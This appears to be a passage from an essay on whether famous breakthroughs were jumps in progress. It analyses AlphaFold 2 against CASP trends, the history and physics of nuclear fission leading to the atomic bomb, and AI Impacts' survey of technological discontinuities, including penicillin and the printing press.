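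AlQuraishi told readers to take his figures with "a mountainful of salt". His ratio depends on a short and uneven history. The 2014 round contributed very little to the average, and he notes that the improvement from 2014 to 2016 was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's, though it generated few if any headlines. Compared with the 2016 improvement alone, the first AlphaFold was on trend.

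He then extended the trend, including AlphaFold's result, and found that the average score on hard targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, in 2022. At that point one could call the problem solved for the overall fold. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and he suspected that people had left the meeting too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

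His verdict after the 2020 round, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), was very different. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed its median score across all targets was around 80, which would have been four years' expected progress in two. When he learned it was 92.4, he wrote that he had never expected to see "a scientific advance so rapid". In 2018 he had expected the typical error in an atom's position to fall to 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 reduced it to 1.6 in 2020.

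AlQuraishi also says he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. He admits that he left this out of his 2018 article, so his later recollection is weaker evidence than the published forecast. He compares AlphaFold 2 to image-recognition software reaching its 2020 accuracy in 2012, which would be an eight-year lead.

### How early was AlphaFold 2?

The following new calculations apply AI Impacts' formula to the averages for hard targets, which CASP reports to one decimal place. The average rose by 12.8 points between 2016 and 2018. If that was 1.8 times the usual gain, the average rose by about 7.1 points in a normal round before AlphaFold, or 3.6 points a year. This estimate is approximate because the 1.8 ratio comes from a slightly different series, in which AlQuraishi tracked the best group, while the averages use the best model from any group.

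At 3.6 points a year, the average would have risen from 52.9 in 2016 to about 67 in 2020 and 85 in 2025. AlphaFold 2 was therefore about five years ahead of the pre-2018 trend, if we count the two AlphaFolds as a single leap.

If the trend includes the first AlphaFold, the lead shrinks to a year. Scores rose by 6.4 points a year from 2016 to 2018, and at that rate they would have reached 85 in 2021 rather than 2020. AlQuraishi's extrapolation gave 2022. But the faster rate comes from a single interval, and AI Impacts generally waits for a third data point before it accepts that a trend has sped up.

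The long record for all targets gives a much larger lead. The best median rose by 13 points from 1994 to 2016, or about 0.6 points a year. At that rate, the next 32.4 points would have taken 55 years, but they took four, so AlphaFold 2 was 51 years ahead of the trend. This estimate is fragile because it depends on rounded data and on the long plateau. If the true median in 2016 was 65 instead of 60, the lead drops to about 30 years.

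### What a ceiling does to the answer

All these figures give every point equal weight, wherever it falls on the scale. Suppose every atom in a model is 3.9 ångströms out of place. The atoms all pass the 4 and 8 ångström tests but fail the two stricter ones, so the model scores 50. Roughly halving the errors to 1.9 ångströms raises the score to 75, and halving them again to 0.9 raises it to 100, after which further improvement can't raise the score. Real models contain a mixture of large and small errors, but their scores have the same limit, so the better a method already is, the fewer points it can still gain.

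There are two common ways to allow for this. One is to track the error, which is 100 minus the score, and to treat each halving of it as equal progress. The other is to use log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (100 − score))

Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.41, while a rise from 85 to 95 adds 1.21.

The choice of scale matters a good deal for AlphaFold 2. In points, the gain in the hard-target average from 2018 to 2020 was 1.5 times the gain from 2016 to 2018. The contrast is sharper when measured by error, since groups removed 27 per cent of the remaining error from 2016 to 2018 and 56 per cent from 2018 to 2020. The table gives AlphaFold 2's lead in years on each scale. The first two rows measure progress from 2016 and the last measures it from 2018.

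| Past trend | Score | Log-odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets, 1994–2016 | 51 | 84 | 126 |
| Hard targets, 2012–2016 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Hard targets, 2016–2018 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

So the same result can count as a large discontinuity, a moderate one or none at all. Against the trend from 2012 to 2016, measuring error instead of score is enough to make AlphaFold 2 a moderate discontinuity.

We can't tell from the past record which scale is right. Before 2018, average scores for hard targets were in the middle of the range, where a straight line fits the score, the log-odds and the logarithm of the error about equally well. The three fits diverge only near the top of the range, and AlphaFold 2 was the first system to score that high.

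The position of the ceiling is also uncertain. Experimental structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would probably not score 100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that results from earlier rounds suggested a practical limit of about 90, yet in 2020 the best models for easy targets averaged about 95. When scores are close to the ceiling, a small change in its assumed position can greatly change the estimated lead. The 13-year lead in the table becomes 16 years if the ceiling for hard targets is 95, and 21 years if it is 90.

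Measures without this kind of upper limit are helpful here. Crystallographers can use a good enough predicted model to interpret X-ray data that they could not otherwise turn into a structure. Before 2020, CASP's assessors did not test models of hard targets for this purpose, because almost none resembled the real protein closely enough. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* describes AlphaFold 2's models as a "step change", and the models helped experimenters solve four of that year's structures. CASP notes that models from other groups would also have worked in some of these cases, so other systems had become useful too.

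This practical evidence and AlQuraishi's failed forecast suggest that a lead of one year is too small. A lead of 50 years or more depends on a plateau that is partly an artefact of changing targets. The most defensible range is about 5 to 13 years, which straddles the threshold for a moderate discontinuity, much as NIF's shot of August 2021 did. The leap was not a robust discontinuity, because the trend before it was too short and irregular to rule out a much smaller lead.

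### One team's lead or the field's progress?

A sceptic might object that one well-funded team moved ahead of a field that was progressing normally, and that protein structure prediction did not jump. AlphaFold 2's most widely shared result can be read this way. Its summed score in the official ranking was 244.0, against 90.8 for the next group, led by David Baker.

Those totals are sums of z-scores, each of which gives the number of standard deviations by which a group's model beat or fell short of the average model for the same protein. According to CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment*, the organisers discard very poor models before they calculate the final z-scores, and limit how much any one failure can count against a group. The totals therefore measure how well a group did relative to the others, and do not show that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate. If every other group had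 improved as much as DeepMind, AlphaFold 2 would have been just as accurate, but its lead would have disappeared. The totals also can't be used to measure progress between rounds, because the average is recalculated each time.

Scores on the hard targets are better evidence. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) covers 38 of them, including some borderline cases. AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6. The best models from all the other groups together averaged 66.5, compared with 62 for the top models of 2018. The other groups therefore account for 4.5 points of the 22.6-point rise since 2018, or a fifth, and DeepMind accounts for the rest.

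The other groups also improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that these groups overtook the first AlphaFold, and that even fully automatic servers roughly matched the best results of 2018. The other groups' average of 66.5 is almost exactly the 67 expected for 2020 from the trend before 2018. The agreement is partly luck, because the sets of proteins differed, but AlQuraishi reached a similar view from the errors in atomic positions. He found that the runner-up in 2020 was roughly on track for the field to meet his forecast for 2022.

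The comparison has biases in both directions. Taking the best model from around a hundred groups for each protein overstates the field's performance, since no single rival did that well across all the proteins. But the proteins were the hardest CASP had yet set, which makes the field's improvement look too small. The field's progress also depended partly on DeepMind, because the leading rivals had adopted many of the first AlphaFold's ideas.

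A performance trend follows the best result, whoever achieves it, so AlphaFold 2's leap counts even though the sceptic is right that only one group made it. Most of the records in AI Impacts' survey also belonged to a single ship, gun or aircraft. The gap between AlphaFold 2 and the other groups does affect how the leap can be explained. The other groups had access to the same public structures and sequences, so growth in the data alone cannot explain AlphaFold 2's lead. The difference must lie mainly in its design and in the resources and organisation behind it.

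DeepMind's lead also shrank once others could use its methods. No single group dominated the 2024 round, and most of the successful entries incorporated some version of AlphaFold, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

### What the score leaves out

Scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all by 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the halt to the limits of the experiments, since predictions for most proteins already agree with the measured structures about as well as they can. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence about whether methods are still improving. AlphaFold 3, which appeared in 2024, looks like a small step on this metric. On 12 single-chain proteins from that year's contest, *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction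 through MSA engineering* gives average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.0 to 83.8 for two versions of AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3's main novelty was its ability to handle other molecules too, including RNA and potential drugs, and a score for single proteins doesn't measure that ability.

AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that, even for one protein, a model can score well and still be wrong at the few atoms where a drug would bind, because the score averages over the whole chain.

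Most proteins work in combination with others, and the leap in predicting how they fit together came later. Groups made little progress on this in 2020. In 2022, after they had adapted deep learning to the task, accuracy at the points of contact almost doubled, according to CASP. It rose a little more in 2024, perhaps because the targets were slightly easier. Antibodies bound to their targets remain difficult to predict, probably because the two partners did not evolve together, so their sequences contain no record of matching mutations. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate models.

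RNA has not had a comparable leap. In 2024 deep learning was still no better than traditional methods at predicting its structure, and both did very poorly when there was no similar structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that there are far fewer known RNA structures than protein structures to learn from. Groups in the contest also did poorly on molecules that switch between several shapes, although it included too few of these for firm conclusions.

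AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape. How the chain reaches that shape, which is what "protein folding" literally means, is a separate problem. In 2020 AlQuraishi thought it might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

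## A new physical effect: nuclear fission and the bomb

The atomic bomb is a much clearer case of discontinuous progress than NIF's August 2021 shot or AlphaFold 2. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. The NIF shot and AlphaFold 2 were each around ten years ahead of trend, and an analyst could reasonably deny that either was a discontinuity.

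The energy came from nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces, which two German chemists discovered in December 1938 while looking for something else. The jump in explosive power is real, but the popular story that the idea of the bomb came just as suddenly is mostly wrong. In that story, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and within a day Leo Szilard had worked out how to release it.

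### A store of energy nobody could open

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. That year the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". During the First World War he wrote that radioactive elements give off nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had ever obtained from the same weight of matter. But they release it over billions of years, and nobody could speed up the release. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of forecasts about this energy.

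Better measurements of atomic masses then showed where the energy came from. According to Einstein's E = mc², a reaction whose products weigh less than its ingredients releases the missing mass as energy. Four hydrogen atoms of weight 1.008 add up to 4.032, while a helium atom weighs about 4, so fusing hydrogen into helium would convert roughly 0.8 per cent of the mass. Francis Aston, whose instrument measured these weights, said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back.

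Aston's figures also covered the heavy elements. The American physicist Robert Millikan noticed that heavy elements would release energy if they broke up, but he thought this hardly mattered because they make up less than 1 per cent of all matter. Badash and colleagues point out that physicists knew the masses well enough to see that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy.

Physicists had no efficient way to set off a nuclear reaction, because nuclei are positively charged and repel protons. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons. Each split released 17 million electron volts (MeV), whereas a chemical reaction releases a few electron volts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the machine would have used about six million times as much energy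 as the reactions released. That same year, in the same laboratory, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which has no charge and can enter a nucleus without being repelled.

### Impossible one day, conceived the next?

Rutherford made his remark at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the next day's report in *The Times*, where he correctly calls proton bombardment "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal". A 1939 biography quotes him making a stronger claim, that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent.

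The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, believes that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Around 1930 Rutherford did tell a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But in 1936 he told a public audience that slow neutrons had opened up "new possibilities" for releasing the energy, which he seems unlikely to have said if he was trying to hide them.

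Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled decades later that he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of a chain reaction. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could keep reacting by itself. Adams (2013), in *Anniversary*, dates the idea to 12 September and says it "worked the first time it was tried", in 1942.

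Szilard's own account is vaguer about the date. He thought that the meeting "must have been August or September or October 1933". According to Badash and colleagues, he first proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction of protons and alpha particles, which had the same fault as Cockcroft and Walton's experiment. Szilard later said that Rutherford threw him out of his office, and this may have turned his attention to neutrons.

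Szilard also had the wrong elements. The patent he applied for in 1934 describes carbon and beryllium exchanging single neutrons and heavier neutral particles that nobody had observed. Beryllium looked promising only because an error in the published mass of helium made it appear unstable. Indium failed too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent to keep it secret, asking to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. The next day a German journal received the paper that reported nuclear fission, the reaction he needed.

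### Four years of splitting uranium without noticing

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934. The group bombarded one element after another with neutrons from a glass tube of beryllium powder and radon, which emitted about a million neutrons a second. Many elements became radioactive and emitted electrons. Fermi explained in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* that a nucleus that has absorbed a neutron generally becomes stable by turning a neutron into a proton, which moves the atom one place up the periodic table. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest known element, so its products looked like new, heavier elements.

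The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested another explanation that year: "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments", which would be isotopes of known elements (quoted in Ptak 2012). Most physicists at the time overlooked her proposal. Badash and colleagues evidently did too, since they write that speculation about splitting heavy elements "seems to have been absent" before the discovery. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explain that researchers had always assumed the products were elements close to uranium in the periodic table, because they had only seen nuclei emit particles with one or two units of charge.

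Bad luck also delayed the discovery. According to an account published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi covered his uranium with a thin sheet to block its ordinary radiation, and the sheet also stopped the fission fragments. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer detected fragments from thorium but thought his Geiger counter was faulty. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) contrasts fission with the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted long before anyone found them. Fission was "totally unexpected", even though physicists had the equipment to find it by 1934.

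Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, showed chemically that irradiating uranium produces barium, whose nucleus has little more than half the mass of uranium's. Working in Berlin, they dissolved irradiated uranium and added barium. When they crystallised the barium out again, some of the radioactivity came with it. They first took the radioactive substance for radium, which behaves much like barium. But repeated crystallisation concentrates radium in some of the crystals, and the new substance stayed evenly spread. As a check, they put known radium isotopes through the same procedure, and these became concentrated as usual. The new substance was therefore barium, but Hahn and Strassmann hesitated to say so outright because it went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics".

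Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped from Germany to Sweden. At Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation. A large nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can stretch it into a dumbbell, and the positive charges at the two ends then push each other apart until the neck breaks. The pieces fly off with about 200 MeV of energy, which matches the energy equivalent of the mass that disappears. When Frisch told Niels Bohr about the idea, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Frisch detected the fragments on 13 January 1939.

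### How a chain reaction grows

One fission releases far too little energy to notice without instruments, so a bomb has to split something like a trillion trillion nuclei almost at once. This is possible only if each fission causes more than one other fission. In March and April 1939, teams in Paris and New York estimated that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off between 2 and 3.5 neutrons on average, and the correct figure is about 2.5.

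The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes:

k = ν × p

Here ν is the number of neutrons each fission releases, and p is the probability that a given neutron splits another nucleus before it escapes or something else absorbs it. If ν is 2.5, k is greater than 1 when p is greater than 0.4. After n generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of kⁿ.

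Small differences in k around 1 therefore have enormous effects. After a thousand generations, fewer than one neutron in 20,000 is left if k is 0.99, while the number has grown about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. If k is 2, the number grows a thousandfold in ten generations and a millionfold in twenty, as the physicist Edward Teller explains in an interview for Web of Stories. At that rate it takes about 80 generations to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated that the whole process would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

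A larger ball of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons escape through the surface and doubling the radius multiplies the volume by eight but the surface area by only four. The critical mass is the amount at which k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, reaches 1. It depends on the material's purity, density and shape.

Natural uranium makes this difficult. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons split easily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. To get round the problem, engineers could either separate out the uranium-235 or surround natural uranium with a material such as graphite, which slows the neutrons and makes them much better at splitting uranium-235.

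### From the laboratory to the bomb

In April 1939 Bohr argued that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". The letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt that August warned that a bomb could destroy a port but might be too heavy for an aircraft. Estimates of the critical mass then fell sharply. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. The British programme was close to being abandoned, and their memorandum kept it going. *Fermi and Szilard* dates the start of the Anglo-American bomb project to late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant had alerted American colleagues to the memorandum.

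Fermi, now in the United States, used graphite. His team built dozens of experimental piles of graphite and uranium, first in New York and then in Chicago, and on 2 December 1942 one of them sustained a chain reaction. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes the event as a quantitative experiment in which Fermi decided on every step and measurement. It followed earlier attempts to produce a chain reaction with beryllium and indium, as well as the dozens of earlier piles.

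The reactor also demonstrated a way to make plutonium, another material suitable for bombs, because uranium-238 turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron. The United States exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. In August it dropped a uranium-235 bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

### How large was the jump?

Explosives improved slowly from gunpowder, which had half the strength of TNT around the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, which had twice its strength in 1942. The Nagasaki bomb was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

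Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 571 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 6,400 years at that rate. AI Impacts' more exact data give about 7,000. If AI Impacts uses a linear trend or leaves out gunpowder, the bomb is still more than 3,000 years ahead of the trend. The jump is therefore large and robust in the senses defined earlier. If anything, these figures are too low, because AI Impacts counts the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in conventional ones.

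### The energy gap and the threshold

One might expect the chain reaction to explain the jump, since k has to pass 1 before anything happens. AI Impacts argues that the main cause was instead the gap between chemical and nuclear energies. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials:

| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
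|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44.4 |
| Hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | Fission | 80,620,000 |

In Grace's list, the next entry above hydrogen is tritium, which has about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases about 17.5 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, or 0.03 per cent of the figure for complete fission, because most of its weight was not nuclear fuel and much of the fuel did not split. A bomb that released a thousandth as much would still have exceeded TNT per kilogram.

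From the mid-1920s, Nikolai Semenov and his colleagues in Leningrad studied chemical reactions that branch and multiply much as fission does. These reactions also have a threshold, but they can release only chemical energy, however fast they run.

The gap is only part of the explanation. Physicists knew from radium by 1903 that nuclear energies were enormous, but explosives didn't improve as a result. Grace also asks why the first nuclear weapons weren't feeble, given that the first jet-propelled cars to take the speed record were only slightly faster than piston-engined ones, despite their much higher potential speed. Her answer is that a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass of material, so engineers could not start with a weak bomb and gradually improve it.

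A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A badly made bomb can blow itself apart before much of its fuel has split, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had the power of only about 10 tons of TNT. A reply under Grace's article points out that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its energy per unit of weight was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The objection still weakens the claim that physics ruled out a weak first bomb. The best account is that the energy gap made a jump of thousands of times possible, while the critical mass and the scarcity of bomb material discouraged small steps on the way.

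### Did the bomb make explosions cheaper?

The jump disappears if the metric is cost. AI Impacts compiled these estimates, adjusted to roughly 2014 prices:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

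Atomic bombs became much cheaper than the equivalent TNT only after 1946. That year, building one more bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as the TNT, or more than ten times as much if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by then.

These figures are weak. The cost of a bomb, $25 million at the time, comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks the pilot of the Nagasaki mission whether he knows what his cargo cost. The TNT price comes from a 1918 congressional hearing, during the First World War. The conventional figures also leave out casings and fuses. Together, the figures can support the claim that the costs were broadly similar, but there is no long price record from which to calculate a lead in years.

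On one reading, the bomb was not a jump in anything buyers cared about. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) rejects one possible explanation for this, that people start projects as soon as they become worthwhile, so new technologies should rarely be sudden bargains. She argues that this doesn't fit the bomb because no government had looked at nuclear weapons earlier and found them too expensive. A few years before 1945, even physicists generally thought them impossible.

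Grace's other article suggests that the United States paid extra for speed. The country developed several methods of enriching uranium in parallel, which accounted for around half the project's cost, and later programmes in other countries were much cheaper. If the United States did pay extra, the similar cost per ton in 1945 partly reflects how much a country at war would pay to have the bomb sooner. Grace calls her explanation speculative.

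The opposing argument is that cost per ton leaves out the cost of delivery. Grace notes that a nuclear attack needs one aircraft where a conventional one needs many, and that aircraft and crews appear to cost much more than the bombs. The Nagasaki bomb released about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which would take roughly 4,000 flights to drop if each bomber carried five tons.

Comparing bombs by energy, however, overstates the difference in damage. The radius within which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it flattens grows with the two-thirds power. One 20-kiloton bomb therefore flattens as much ground as about 740 well-spaced one-ton charges. At AI Impacts' prices, the TNT for those charges costs about a fortieth as much as the atomic bomb, but delivering it takes about 150 flights instead of one. The calculation ignores fire and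 radiation and assumes perfect aim for the conventional bombs.

So the bomb was an expensive way to buy explosive energy and, judged by blast alone, an even more expensive way to flatten ground. But it greatly increased the destruction one aircraft could carry, which cost per ton does not measure. Few could have counted on this beforehand. In March 1939 Szilard thought a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aircraft. The bomb of 1945 is better understood as an advance in delivery than in cost, and the case for this reading grew stronger as the weapons became more powerful. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, tested in 1961, yielded 50 megatons, 2,500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb.

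### Who saw it coming?

| Date | Who | Evidence available | Expectation | Years before the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Soddy | Radioactivity | Enormous explosive energy, if someone found a "detonator" | 42 |
| 1914 | The novelist H. G. Wells | Radioactivity | Atomic bombs that destroy cities | 31 |
| 1933–34 | Szilard | The neutron | A chain reaction, and possibly bombs | 11–12 |
| 1934 | The physicist Lev Landau | The neutron | Usable energy, if a neutron reaction released more neutrons | 11 |
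| Early 1939 | Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and others | Fission | Bombs of unknown size | 6 |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Fission of uranium-235 | A bomb needing a few kilograms of uranium-235 | 5 |

The early forecasters were right about the amount of energy but had no way to predict when anyone would release it. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought it might happen soon or take a century. Two years later the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the Moon first. More knowledge did not always improve the forecasts. In 1936 Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the "remoter this goal seems to become".

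Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, credits Szilard with imagining the chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first reactor and twelve before the bomb. The historian Spencer Weart writes that "he and he alone" had concentrated on nuclear energy and secrecy for all that time. Others had also thought of the reaction. Landau stated the condition for it clearly in 1934, and in January 1939 the American physicist John Dunning wrote in his notebook that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932-35". Szilard stood out because he kept working on the idea and took the military danger seriously. His advantage was knowing what to look for, which became useful only when Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission. In a letter that January, quoted in OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote that their discovery "revives all the hopes and fears" he had had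 in 1934 and 1935.

Once fission was known, other physicists caught up within weeks. Oppenheimer at first thought he had proved that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission fragments on a colleague's oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

Fermi was more cautious. When Szilard urged secrecy in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. He was judging whether fission released enough neutrons, which nobody had yet tested. He had thought of the possibility independently and was preparing his own experiment. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi's group soon found them too. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes straight from Szilard's 1933 idea to Fermi's "Nuts!", as if Fermi had been judging the original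 proposal.

For another year, it was uncertain whether anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. When Britain went to war that September, the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, still thought a bomb could not be made. Frisch and Peierls produced their estimate the following spring.

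## How often famous breakthroughs turn out to be jumps

Of the three breakthroughs examined so far, only the atomic bomb was clearly a jump, but three cases are too few to show how common jumps are. In AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, 12 of 38 trends contain a large, robust discontinuity, and most of the famous inventions in the survey did not produce one.

### How AI Impacts found its cases

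AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. Researchers then looked for data on metrics close to each suggestion. They favoured metrics that had clear records and seemed likely to show a jump, and left out metrics that nobody cares about. By the end of 2019, they had not examined, or had only partly examined, around fifty of the suggestions.

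The completed cases fall into 21 areas, from ship size to cotton ginning.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All (more than 10 years ahead) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (at least 100 years ahead) | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust discontinuities, since one event can put several trends ahead at once. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt accounts for three of the 14, because AI Impacts tracks the tallest structures in three overlapping ways.

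The robustness test removes almost two-thirds of the large discontinuities. Grace expects more checking could change the list of robust events by one or two, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. She also noticed a fairly sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

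### Four ways to state the frequency

AI Impacts reports several rates for large robust discontinuities. They differ by a factor of hundreds because they measure different things.

| Question | All trends | Only trends with such a jump |
|---|---|---|
| How many trends contain one at some point? | 32% | |
| How many new data points are one? | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| How likely is one in a given year? | 0.1% | 0.2% |
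| How much of all progress came from them? | 14% | 38% |

The 32 per cent figure covers whole recorded histories, thousands of years for buildings, so it is a poor guide to the next decade. At 0.1 per cent a year, a trend has about a 1 per cent chance of a large robust discontinuity within ten years and about a 10 per cent chance within a century. The 1.4 per cent figure is useful when someone has just announced a new result and nobody has compared it with the trend. Large jumps are rare, but together they supplied about a seventh of the progress in an average trend.

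The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then took the mean, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. If one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 3,900 years, the mean of their yearly rates is about 0.5 per cent, but pooling them gives two jumps in 4,000 years, or 0.05 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent. Thousands of ancient years with poor data dominate the pooled figure.

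Both figures are probably too low for a modern technology. Nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, and by a new count from AI Impacts' case descriptions, they produced 11 of the 14 discontinuities. If all 38 trends had run from 1850 to 2020, that would be 11 discontinuities in about 6,500 years of trend history, or 0.17 per cent a year. Many of the trends began later, so their modern rate was higher, and the chance of a discontinuity within a decade was probably at least 2 per cent.

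### Famous inventions without a robust jump

Doctors first gave penicillin to a patient in 1941, and American companies were mass-producing it by 1944. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) covers four metrics. Reported American cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, but the largest departure from the trend, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress at the previous rate. The case records begin in 1941, so there is very little earlier trend to compare against. The records of deaths go back further. Their largest departure equalled five years of progress and came in about 1940, but in June 1942 there was still only enough American penicillin for ten patients. The US Surgeon General had launched a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which may explain part of the early fall. AI Impacts finds the timing strange and accepts that it may have misunderstood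 something.

The other two metrics are how well the treatment worked and how much time and suffering it involved for patients. Before penicillin, patients took arsenic and bismuth for about a year. The treatment cured more than 90 per cent of those who completed the course, but perhaps only a quarter did. Penicillin took about eight days, so nearly everyone could finish, and it cured roughly 85 per cent. Of every 100 patients who began treatment, the older drugs therefore cured about 23 and penicillin about 85. The comparison is rough because the studies may define a cure differently.

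This nearly fourfold rise is the best candidate for a jump in the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no yearly record to compare it with. Progress was already fast, since the arsenic drugs had replaced mercury around 1910, and mercury killed many patients without clearly helping the rest. Syphilis also accounts for only part of penicillin's fame. In March 1942 doctors used half of the American supply on one patient with blood poisoning, a kind of infection AI Impacts did not study.

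For the printing press, the main obstacle is missing data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) uses historians' estimates of how many books Western Europe produced per century. Output had been doubling every 104 years, and after Gutenberg built his press in about 1439 it doubled every 43 years, a lasting change in growth rate. The figure for 1500 is also 180 years ahead of trend, but the series has only one point per century up to then, and the figure for 900 is 161 years ahead with no press to explain it. Book prices in England also dropped sharply. However, only 32 price quotes survive from before 1450, and prices in them appear to drop similarly around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment.

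AI Impacts would have preferred to track pages produced per worker-hour, but it found no early figures. One estimate is that the printing press cut the cost of a book about 340-fold, which is 8.4 halvings. If the whole fall came at once, it was a large discontinuity unless the cost of copying by hand had already been halving about every twelve years, which is hard to believe. Book prices fell more slowly. One estimate for the Netherlands has real prices falling about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. The press may well have caused a jump in the cost of copying, and it is among the cases without a robust jump mainly because the surviving records are poor.

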